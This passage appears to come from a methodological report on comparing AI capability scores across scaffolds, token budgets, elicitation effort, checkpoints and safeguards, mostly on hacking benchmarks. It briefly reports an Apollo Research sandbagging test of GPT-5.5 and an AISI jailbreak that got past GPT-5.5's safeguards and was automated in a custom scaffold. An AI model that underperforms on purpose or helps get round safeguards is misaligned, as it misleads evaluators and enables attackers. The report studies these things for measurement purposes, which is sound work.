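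## Scaffolds and token budgets

METR's change of evaluation software significantly affected only two of the five models it compared. The effects of a scaffold and of a larger token budget both depend on the model, so an analyst can't correct for either with a single number.

### What a scaffold does

As in the Cybench runs, the model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer and in how they handle memory. Some also show the model how many tokens remain.

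Long runs outgrow the context window, the most text a model can read at once. Cybench's scaffold avoids this by dropping older rounds, while other scaffolds use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Memory handling can greatly change a score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

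Mixing ARC-AGI-3 scores from the standard setup with scores from one adapted for OpenAI's models produces false gains. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% on the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, but 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

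### METR's comparison of four scaffolds

Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are also scaffolds, and each developer has tuned its product for its own models. METR (2026) tested whether models reach longer time horizons with these products than with METR's own, more general scaffolds.

| Scaffold | How it chooses the next action |
|---|---|
| ReAct | the model acts, sees the result and acts again |
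| Triframe | an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, raters compare them, and only the highest-rated action runs |
| Codex | a simple loop like ReAct's, with longer prompts and a better file editor |
| Claude Code | a simple loop that can start subagents to search code or plan |

METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, keeping each model's token budget the same (8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5). METR compared the results by bootstrapping, which recalculates the horizons many times from random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so there is no sign that either scaffold is better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may do better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

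The products may have gained so little because they normally have a person checking on the work, while METR's tasks run without one. In METR's transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes finished a plan that it had found to be poor instead of starting again.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equivalent, because horizon estimates for strong models are so imprecise that a moderate effect could go unnoticed. The scaffold also varies between models in METR's series. Preliminary measurements suggest Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each model's published horizon comes from the scaffold that seems to suit it. This is appropriate for tracking the best ability anyone can elicit, but less so for comparing models under identical conditions.

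### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Larger effects appear in Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a test of general assistance that requires web browsing, file reading and reasoning over several steps. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions, in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the simple loop;
- planner-actor-rater, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts and a third reviews progress;
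- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

For each model, Starace subtracted the lowest of the three scores from the highest. On the harder questions, this gap ranged from 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with failed runs counted as wrong answers. Some of those failures came from a software defect that mostly affected Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. When Starace removed the affected runs, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 14 points to 28 on the harder questions and shrank from 13 points to 3 on the easier ones.

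Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. But after the correction, the opposite was true of Anthropic's models on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7 gained the most from a planning scaffold. An analyst who measures a new scaffold's effect on an older model therefore cannot safely assume the same effect on its successor.

Planning is not the only cause of the 28-point gap. ReAct came with a web browser, while both planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored clearly lower with ReAct than with either planning scaffold, so the gap coincides with the difference in tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. Writing a plan may replace some of the reasoning the models would otherwise have done, in which case the gap would be smaller with reasoning on.

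The gap statistic also exaggerates small effects, because the highest of three noisy scores exceeds the lowest even when the scaffolds are equally good. If the scores had independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 points, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points are therefore weak evidence that scaffolds matter for that model.

Changing the scaffold may affect rankings less than scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which absolute scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the order stayed stable. Stable rankings are only partly enough for a score series, which also needs the sizes of the gains.

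### Other reasons benchmark runs disagree

In an account of why benchmark results differ, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompt wording mattered much less on GPQA-Diamond, a simple test format with 198 multiple-choice science questions. An OpenAI open-weight model scored between 74% and 80% on it with different prompts and settings, and the differences were not statistically significant.

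Epoch also ran several downloadable models through different hosting companies, keeping everything else the same. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others imposed lower token limits than they advertised. The service that forwarded requests to one host did not pass on the correct reasoning effort setting. Epoch counted these errors as failures in this experiment, though its regular benchmark results rarely include them.

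Hosts served GLM-4.6, one of the newer models in the experiment, noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Epoch notes that serving bugs like these usually disappear over time. A score from a model's first days may therefore be too low and make the latest gain in a series look smaller than it was. The analyst should record the host and the date of the run, and check how the tester counted failed requests.

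Epoch recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to assess the strongest capabilities available. When a tester replaces a standard scaffold mid-series, the analyst needs results from models tested with both scaffolds to correct for the change, and those models should vary in strength and developer. If the only model tested with both is an old one, marking a break in the series is safer than correcting the scores.

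A tester who wants the highest score a model can reach may try several scaffolds and keep the best result. This favors models tested with more scaffolds, partly because each extra trial is another chance to get a lucky score. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another, as METR does with its development set, removes the advantage from luck but not the advantage from extra effort.

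### Success rises with the token budget

A budget can make a capable model look weak by stopping it before it finishes. To measure this, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks with much higher limits than usual, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds of the loop). Both used compaction or something similar to let the models keep track of long runs.

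Older models often stopped improving after a modest budget because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and older models also improved, but by less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If S(b₀) is the score with budget b₀ and s is the gain per doubling, then

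S(b) = S(b₀) + s × log₂(b/b₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grows by a factor of 25, or 4.64 doublings, and the score rises by 25 percentage points, so s is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would score 17.5% with 10 million tokens and would need about 660 million to reach 50%.

The line can't continue forever in either direction, because in this illustration it reaches zero at about 1 million tokens and no score can pass 100%. It may also be flatter for tasks other than hacking. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the software time horizon barely changed.

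AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The larger gain for newer models is better supported, because AISI compared models with the same type of scaffold.

### Why one correction factor fails

Suppose an older model and its successor both score 5% with 2 million tokens. The older model gains only 2 points each time the token budget doubles, while its successor gains points at the rate in AISI's illustration.

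| Model | Gain per doubling | Score at 2 million tokens | Score at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2.0 points | 5% | 14.3% |
| Newer | 5.4 points | 5% | 30% |

A tester who raised the cap between the two models would publish 5% and then 30%. An analyst might try to correct the second score by subtracting the 9.3 points that the older model's slope implies over this range. That would put the newer model at 20.7% with 2 million tokens, a gain of almost 16 points, when the real gain at that budget is zero.

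Multiplying the older model's score by the newer model's rate of improvement doesn't work either. The newer model's score rises sixfold between 2 million and 50 million tokens, and applying that factor to the older model would put it at 30% with 50 million tokens, about twice its actual score. The analyst needs to have at least one of the models measured at both budgets. Measuring the newer model at both allows a comparison at 2 million tokens that is exact apart from chance, and measuring the older model at both allows the same at 50 million.

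### Replaying a run with a lower cap

One long run can supply scores for many smaller budgets. If the log records how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, the analyst can count every success that came after a lower cap as a failure:

score at cap b = (number of runs that succeeded within b tokens) / (number of runs)

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies this method to hacking and defence tests, with caps in both tokens and dollars. On Cybench, success rose with both caps, but by amounts that varied widely between models. Each comparison uses the same run, so random variation between runs cannot create a difference.

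Replaying a run can only show results for budgets up to the run's original cap. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed almost no gain from a larger budget on Cybench, but its original run had a low cap, so the replay could test only a small increase. A flat curve up to the original cap is not reliable evidence about larger budgets.

A model that is told its token budget may also behave differently when the budget is small. METR points out that an agent short of tokens might submit many of its answers just before the limit. In a replay of a longer run, the same model would still be working at that point and would be scored as failing, so the replayed score would be too low. The problem is smaller for tests that don't show the model a token count.

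A tester can continue an old series by running each new model with a large token budget, logging the token count at each success, and calculating a second score that counts only the successes within the old cap. The tester can check this score against a few runs made at the old cap.

### The Lyptus rerun

Lyptus Research used METR's method to estimate time horizons for hacking in its 2026 report *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*. It found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*) with a budget of 2 million tokens per task. With 10 million, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

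In the rerun, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon grew by a factor of 3.4, or 1.76 doublings. Lyptus estimated that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the rerun raised this one model's horizon by as much as ten months of the trend would. A chart that showed GPT-5.3 Codex at 10.5 hours and every other model's horizon under the 2-million-token cap would greatly exaggerate the latest increase.

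The larger token budget may not explain all of the improvement. According to a summary of the report, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the rerun covered only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. Those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens, while first-round successes still counted toward the total.

Let p be the model's chance of solving a task with 2 million tokens and q its chance with 10 million. A fresh attempt at 10 million would succeed with probability q. If attempts are independent, rerunning only the failures gives

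p + (1 − p) × q

If the extra tokens made no difference, q would equal p and this would be the formula for pass@2. A 50% chance of success on a task would then rise to 75% through the second attempt alone.

A second attempt can greatly increase a time horizon. A model with two attempts at a task needs only a 29% chance of success on each to succeed at least once half the time. On the logistic curve, the chance of success falls to 29% at a task length of H × 2.41^(1/β), where H is the single-attempt horizon. A second attempt therefore multiplies the horizon by 2.4 if β is 1 and by 4.3 if β is 0.6. If β was about 0.7, a second attempt could explain all of Lyptus's increase.

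That is an extreme case, because it assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard for the model and that attempts are independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail, so a second attempt adds much less. The larger budget probably accounts for a good part of the rise, but we can't tell how much from the two published horizons.

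The tester could settle this with a control, by rerunning the same failures with the original 2 million tokens and comparing the result with the rerun at 10 million. Both scores would include a second attempt, and the expected difference would be (1 − p)(q − p), which is zero if the larger budget has no effect. Running every task afresh at 10 million tokens would cost more but would measure q directly. Continuing the failed runs from where they stopped would also avoid a second attempt.

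The 10.5-hour figure also depends on extrapolation, because the longest tasks in the summary's list of benchmarks take experts 6.8 hours. As with METR's longest horizons, small changes in success rates or in the shape of the curve could change the estimate considerably.

### AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens

Without the token cap on its main hacking series, AISI finds success rates too high to calculate time horizons. The suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the strongest models begin to fail without the cap.

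Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the capped result on that task reflects the budget rather than a lack of skill.

The cap understates the newest models' capabilities most, because they benefit more than older models from extra tokens. The gap between AISI's series and what a well-funded attacker could achieve therefore tends to grow with each generation. The extra tokens cost little. In the experiment with a 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

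A fixed cap also favors models that use fewer tokens. If a new model needs 2 million tokens for a task that took its predecessor 4 million, the new model passes and the old one fails, even though both could solve it with a larger budget. Using fewer tokens is a real improvement because it makes attacks cheaper, but it is different from being able to solve harder problems. AISI's doubling times measure progress under the cap, so they include both kinds of improvement.

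### When a new tokenizer shrinks the cap

A tokenizer is the part of a model's software that divides text into tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new one, and Anthropic warned that the same input could produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of text. At the upper end, a cap kept at 2.5 million tokens allows only as much text as about 1.85 million old tokens (2.5/1.35), a 26% reduction.

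This reduction equals 0.43 of a doubling. At 5.4 points per doubling, it would lower the score by about 2.3 points. That is small compared with the effect of a new scaffold, but it happens without any change in the tester's settings, so a record that lists the cap as "2.5 million tokens" for both models would not show it.

A change in how much text the model writes can offset or add to the tokenizer's effect on token counts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Opus 4.7 thinks more than Opus 4.6 at higher effort levels, particularly late in long runs, but Anthropic found that it used fewer tokens overall on an internal coding test. Solving a task in fewer words is part of the model's performance, but splitting the same words into more tokens is not, so analysts should still account for the tokenizer.

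*Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) presents a tool that counts the tokens in one text under different Claude models. To correct the cap, a tester could run transcripts from the older model through both tokenizers and multiply the cap by the average ratio of the newer model's token count to the older model's. If the ratio were 1.35, the equivalent cap for Opus 4.7 would be about 3.4 million tokens. Transcripts from the test itself are the right sample, since code and command output may have a different ratio from ordinary prose.

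### Tokens, turns, time or money

Every kind of cap leaves something free to vary between models.

| Cap | Example | What can change while the cap stays the same | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.5 million per task (AISI) | the tokenizer; whether text that the model reads again counts | comparing models under fixed conditions |
| Turns | 1,000 (Irregular); 15 (Cybench) | how much the model thinks and does in each turn | tests where each action has a cost or risk |
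| Time | a limit in minutes or hours | hardware, demand on the host, failed requests | attacks that must finish before a defender responds |
| Money | $0.80 per attempt (a replay in *Beyond Success Rate*) | prices, discounts, charges for tools | estimating what an attacker can afford |

How a tester counts repeated text can matter more than the tokenizer. In a simple loop, the model rereads the whole conversation every round. If all the reread text counts toward the cap, a conversation that is already 100,000 tokens long uses 2.5 million tokens in 25 rounds. Compaction shortens the conversation, which allows more rounds under the same cap. If the tester counts only new text, the same cap allows a far longer run.

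Turns are easy to count but are a poor measure of how much work a model does. One model may issue a single command per turn, while another writes a long program that does the work of twenty commands. A model that generates long reasoning before each action can also use far more computation than another within the same 15 turns.

Money is the closest measure of what limits an attacker, but a fixed dollar cap mixes changes in price with changes in ability. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. With the same mix of input and output, a dollar cap would buy 40% as many tokens from Astra as from Sol. At 5.4 points per doubling, this would lower Astra's score by about 7 points. If a developer halved its prices, scores under the same cap would rise without any new model.

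A log of the tokens, turns, elapsed time and spending at the moment of success would let an analyst work out whether each run would have succeeded under any of these caps. Most published scores come without such a log. An older score with a lower cap than the rest of the series can still serve as a lower limit on what that model would have achieved with the larger budget, provided the tasks, scaffold and counting rule match. If the cap is unknown, the error could be in either direction, and the score should stay out of the trend.

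## Elicitation effort, checkpoints and safeguards

Elicitation effort is harder to record than a token budget, and testers tend to get better at elicitation, so scores in a series can rise partly because testers were more skilled when they evaluated the newer models. Scores also depend on which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were active during the run.

### Equal effort or best effort

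OpenAI describes two ways to compare models. In a controlled comparison, the tasks, scoring and budget stay fixed, and every model uses the same scaffold or small set of scaffolds, chosen in advance. Under strong elicitation, each model gets the most effective setup a capable user could reasonably build for it. If testers compare models under different optimized setups, OpenAI wants them to label the result as a comparison of systems.

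If testers put the same elicitation effort into every model, their own growing skill cannot explain a higher score. But the same setup can suit one model better than another, so the gap between two models can depend heavily on which setup is used for both. *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2025) tested models on reproducing known software flaws. With "thinking" (extra reasoning before each answer) switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 7.7%. Switching it on raised GPT-5 to 22.0% but improved Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly.

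Prompts can have the same problem. Anthropic warned users that Claude Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, so old prompts may produce unexpected results and need retuning. A tester who kept the prompts from an older model might underestimate Opus 4.7.

Best-effort elicitation is closer to what a determined attacker would do, since attackers choose whatever setup works. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure when the aim is to establish what a model can do. But scores then depend on how hard each evaluator tried. Tencent (2026) reported that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 solved 84.0% of CyberGym's tasks inside Tencent's own security system, while Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code. Tencent's score is slightly above the 83.1% published for Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody has published a score for Mythos Preview in Tencent's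 system, so the two scores do not show which model is stronger.

More effort doesn't always produce a higher score. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at the "high" effort setting and 59.5% at the "max" setting. Anthropic published the lower score as its main result to avoid cherry-picking. On BrowseComp, a web research test, the same model did better with thinking disabled. A tester who promises best effort therefore has to say how many settings they tried and whether the published score is the best of them.

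Neither approach works if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test. The result is reassuring for that test, but a model that recognizes a test might behave differently elsewhere.

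### Old models with the effort of their day

A series becomes biased when each model's score dates from its own launch and elicitation improves between launches. The published gain then combines the difference between the models with the effect of better elicitation. To separate the two, the tester can rerun the older model with the elicitation used on the newer one.

Comparing an old model's best known score with a new model's launch score can also understate progress. Users and researchers may have spent months finding better setups for the old model, while the new one had only a few weeks of testing before launch.

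### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on CyberGym

CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source software. The model gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved 66.6% of the tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 51.0% for Opus 4.5 and 29.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 ran at default effort with thinking off, although it had a separate tool for writing down its reasoning between steps.

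In April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored 73.1%, 6.5 points above the February score for Opus 4.6. But in a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic raised the older model's score to 73.8% because it had updated its "harness parameters to better elicit cyber capability". Opus 4.7 scored 0.7 points below that revised figure.

The rerun makes Opus 4.6 an overlap model. The apparent gain splits into the difference between the models under the new parameters and the effect of those parameters on Opus 4.6:

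73.1 − 66.6 = (73.1 − 73.8) + (73.8 − 66.6) = −0.7 + 7.2

Better elicitation accounts for more than all of the apparent gain, assuming Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 with the updated parameters. That is presumably why it rescored the older model.

The remaining 0.7-point loss, about 10 of 1,507 tasks, could easily be due to chance. If we treat the two scores, both near 73%, as independent samples, their difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Both models were tested on the same tasks, which should make the real error smaller, but probably not small enough to distinguish the models. The 7.2-point effect of the new parameters is more than four times the 1.6-point standard error.

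Little progress on CyberGym would also be unsurprising, because Anthropic experimented during training with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability relative to its other skills. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 96% on Cybench. In attacks on Firefox, full successes rose from 0.8% to 1.2% and partial successes from 22.8% to 45.2%. Overall, the two models look similar, with some improvement on the Firefox test. An analyst who used the February score for Opus 4.6 would have concluded that hacking ability on CyberGym had kept rising despite Anthropic's efforts to hold it back.

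Anthropic does not name the parameters it changed, so outsiders cannot apply the same correction to Opus 4.5. Adding 7.2 points to its 51.0% would assume that both models benefit equally, which the thinking experiment shows is an unsafe assumption. The defensible choice is to report two short series, one with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at 29.8%, 51.0% and 66.6%, and the other with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at 73.8% and 73.1%. Joining Opus 4.5's old score to Opus 4.6's new one would inflate the gain from 15.6 points to 22.8.

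Mythos Preview is harder to place in the series. *CyberGym*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's card for the model compares its score of 0.83 with 0.67 for Opus 4.6, the score from before the update. The Opus 4.7 card, published soon afterwards, gives 83% for Mythos Preview and 74% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's lead shrank from about 16 points to about 9, although its score stayed the same. If Anthropic had already used the new parameters for Mythos Preview, the first comparison exaggerated its lead. If it had used the old ones, Mythos Preview might score higher with the new ones, and the second comparison may understate its lead.

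Corrections like this one are easy to miss. Anthropic's changelog in a later edition of the Opus 4.6 card runs to 6 March 2026 and lists small corrections to the scores on three other tests. The CyberGym update came the following month, in the announcement of a different model. Epoch AI did find it and changed its entry for Opus 4.6 to 74%. An analyst should check later models' documents for revised scores of earlier models.

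### Two scores for GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 has two reported CyberGym scores, 66.3% and 79.0%. The higher score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (23 April 2026). OpenAI ran its models at "xhigh", a very high reasoning effort setting, in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from that of the public product.

The origin of the lower score is less clear. jcmunera's *Claude Opus 4.7 cyber safeguards verification program* gives 66.3% for GPT-5.4 and 73.1% for Opus 4.7 without naming the tester. The 66.3% probably comes from Anthropic's launch comparison for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic says used the best reported version of GPT-5.4 available through the API. The words "best reported" suggest that Anthropic took the score from an existing source. OpenAI did not publish its 79.0% until after that launch.

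Lower reasoning effort, a different scaffold or refusals could each explain part of the 12.7-point gap. Reasoning effort is a plausible cause because GPT-5 scored much higher with thinking, but no published GPT-5.4 runs vary these conditions one at a time.

The choice of score for GPT-5.4 changes both the ranking and the trend. GPT-5.4 is 6.8 points behind Opus 4.7 if its score is 66.3%, and 5.9 points ahead if its score is 79.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% in OpenAI's table, which is 2.8 points above GPT-5.4's 79.0% in the same table and 15.5 points above 66.3%. A series of OpenAI models should use the two scores from OpenAI's table. A comparison with Opus 4.7 covers each model together with its setup, because each company chose the setup for its own model.

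| Model | CyberGym score | Conditions | Scores it can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 51.0% | Anthropic's February comparison | Opus 4.6 at 66.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | thinking off, default effort | Opus 4.5 at 51.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | updated parameters | Opus 4.7 at 73.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | presumably updated parameters | Opus 4.6 at 73.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | parameters not stated | none without more information |
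| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | tester and setup not stated | none |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | xhigh effort, research environment | GPT-5.5 at 81.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.7% | Zhipu, with Claude Code | none here |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.0% | Tencent's own system | none here |

Copying errors can also attach a score to the wrong model. A table in The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* lists 73.1% for "Claude Opus 4", but OpenAI's table lists that score for Opus 4.7. Recording it under Opus 4 would date an April 2026 result to May 2025.

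### A 2025 forecast with two levels of elicitation

One way to handle differences in effort is to draw separate trend lines for low and high elicitation, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted how a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two models' answers, would rise with its release date, and then predicted scores on agent tests from the Elo rating. They forecast that at the beginning of 2026, general-purpose agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, and the best agents would score 87%.

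The 33-point gap between the lines equals several generations of progress on many tests. The researchers warned that their forecast might be too cautious because their method left out recent gains from giving models more computation while they work.

The low-elicitation forecast was too low. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in a simple scaffold with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. This was 23 points above that forecast, more than three months before the forecast date. Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November, a little below the high-elicitation forecast.

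This is probably because developers had begun training models to reason at length and work in agent loops, so the models needed less help from elaborate scaffolds. Adding a constant 33 points to correct low-effort scores would have put Sonnet 4.5 above 100%. Some of the rise may also reflect memorization. When Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified for its April 2026 comparison, it found signs that models had memorized some problems, though Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 without those problems.

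### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Even when elicitation effort is constant, one model name can refer to versions of different strength. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range.

AISI reported that the newer checkpoint completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the previously unsolved second range, in 3 of 10.

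The result on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes in 20 attempts would still split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower strengthen the evidence for improvement, and Epoch AI also found the newer version much stronger across the tests it combined. AISI concludes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

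Mixing the versions confused the comparison with GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's scores on expert-level hacking tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. That was a fair description of the early checkpoint, but Epoch AI explains that Anthropic gave the stronger April version to its partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software.

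### Which date a point should carry

The right date depends on the question the series answers.

| Question | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is a developer's best model improving? | any checkpoint, including unreleased ones | when the developer produced the checkpoint |
| What could users do with the models available to them? | the version they received | when they received it |
| What did outsiders know at the time? | the version in the report | when the tester published the result |

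In a series about access, the April version of Mythos Preview should be dated 7 April 2026, because Glasswing partners received it that day. The early checkpoint should be left out of that series. In a series about the developer's progress, the early checkpoint should be given the date Anthropic produced it or, if that is unknown, a range ending on the day AISI received it.

Publication dates would mislead for either purpose. AISI published its results for the early version around the time partners already had the stronger one, and published the newer results weeks later. A chart based on those dates would show a sudden improvement in May, even though no new version came out that month.

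The date assigned to a rescored model's result depends on what the series measures. In a series that compares models at equal effort, Opus 4.6's 73.8% belongs at the model's release in February, because the April rerun measured the same model. In a series that tracks what people could elicit at each date, the February score is 66.6%, because the 73.8% was not known until April. Tencent's 84.0% with GLM-5.1 belongs in July 2026 in that second series, because Tencent reported it then, even though the model is older.

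### The best of several snapshots, and the o1 card

Developers often test several checkpoints, or snapshots, before release. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple helpful-only snapshots, multiple with safety training, and the final candidate. Different snapshots did best in different areas. Many of the published dangerous capability scores come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

Reporting the highest score from any snapshot on each test is a cautious way to decide on safeguards, because it reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. But the scores may come from different snapshots and so describe no single model, and the highest score is also inflated by chance. Suppose several equally capable snapshots take a test with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of two scores will exceed their true ability by 1.7 points on average, and the highest of five by 3.5 points. A developer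 that went from two snapshots to five would gain almost 2 points without any improvement in its models. The final version's score is therefore better for a score series. If only the highest score is available, the analyst should record how many snapshots were tested.

The opposite problem arises when a developer tests one version and releases a later one. In OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, external red teaming and the tests of dangerous capabilities used a near-final checkpoint, while some other safety tests used the version released on 5 December. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that the card's results did not describe the model people were using. OpenAI maintained that the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, on the same base model, and that the earlier results still applied.

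OpenAI may have been right about o1, but small changes of this kind can affect agent tests, where one badly formatted command can end a run. Only rerunning some of the tests on the released version could show whether it was. Without a rerun, the score should be labeled with the checkpoint's name and date instead of the product's.

### Refusals and safeguards

A model may fail a task because it cannot do it or because it refuses to try. Let r be the share of questions that a model refuses and a its accuracy on the rest. Testers can then publish three different scores:

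- refusals counted as failures: (1 − r) × a
- refusals left out: a
- refusals counted as successes: (1 − r) × a + r

A test can be scored with refusals counted as failures, counted as successes, or left out, and any two of these scores determine the third. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra on the virology test are 55.78% with refusals counted as failures and 63.11% with them counted as successes. These imply that the model refused 7.33% of the questions and answered 60.2% of the rest correctly. SecureBio's 57.8% leaves out refused questions, so it should be compared with 60.2%. Comparing it with 55.78% would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that SecureBio had found the higher score.

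If the model would still give the same answers to the questions it didn't refuse, the score it would get if it refused nothing must lie between the first and third measures, which are 55.78% and 63.11% for Astra. Using 60.2% as an estimate of that score is riskier, because models are more likely to refuse the most sensitive questions, which may also be the hardest.

A change in the refusal rate can hide progress. Suppose an older model answers every question and gets 50% right. Its successor refuses a fifth of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right. If refusals count as failures, the successor scores 48%, and the series shows a decline.

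Tests of a helpful-only model largely avoid this problem. They are the right basis for a series about what a model can do, and for assessing threats from people who steal a model or get around its safeguards. Tests of the safeguarded version show what ordinary users can get from it. Bowen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test and report both, because a low score after mitigation may hide a dangerous ability that only weak safeguards hold back, and a high score before mitigation may exaggerate the danger from a well-protected product. Bowen and colleagues also found that companies rarely tested both versions.

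A safeguarded score can understate what an attacker could achieve. Expert testers at AISI found a jailbreak, a method of getting around safeguards, that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that the testers then built a custom scaffold that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout long runs.

Model versions for security professionals may also break a score series. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, an earlier preview of the Cyber version was meant mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals. The 3.8-point difference may therefore reflect both fewer refusals and greater skill. To separate the two effects, an analyst needs the number of tasks each version refused.

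Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with automatic blocks on high-risk hacking requests. If outside testers reran Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 through ordinary public accounts, the newer model could score lower because of the blocks alone. Anthropic's verification program for security professionals may give testers fewer restrictions, but a series should not mix results from verified and ordinary accounts. When the only score for an older model comes from a safeguarded version and the refusal rate is unknown, the analyst can treat that score as a lower limit on what the model could do without safeguards.

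## Linking scores from different tests

Most series of dangerous capability scores are short, because models saturate the test or its owner rebuilds it. To follow progress for longer, an analyst has to link scores from different tests. The four main methods require increasingly strong assumptions.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
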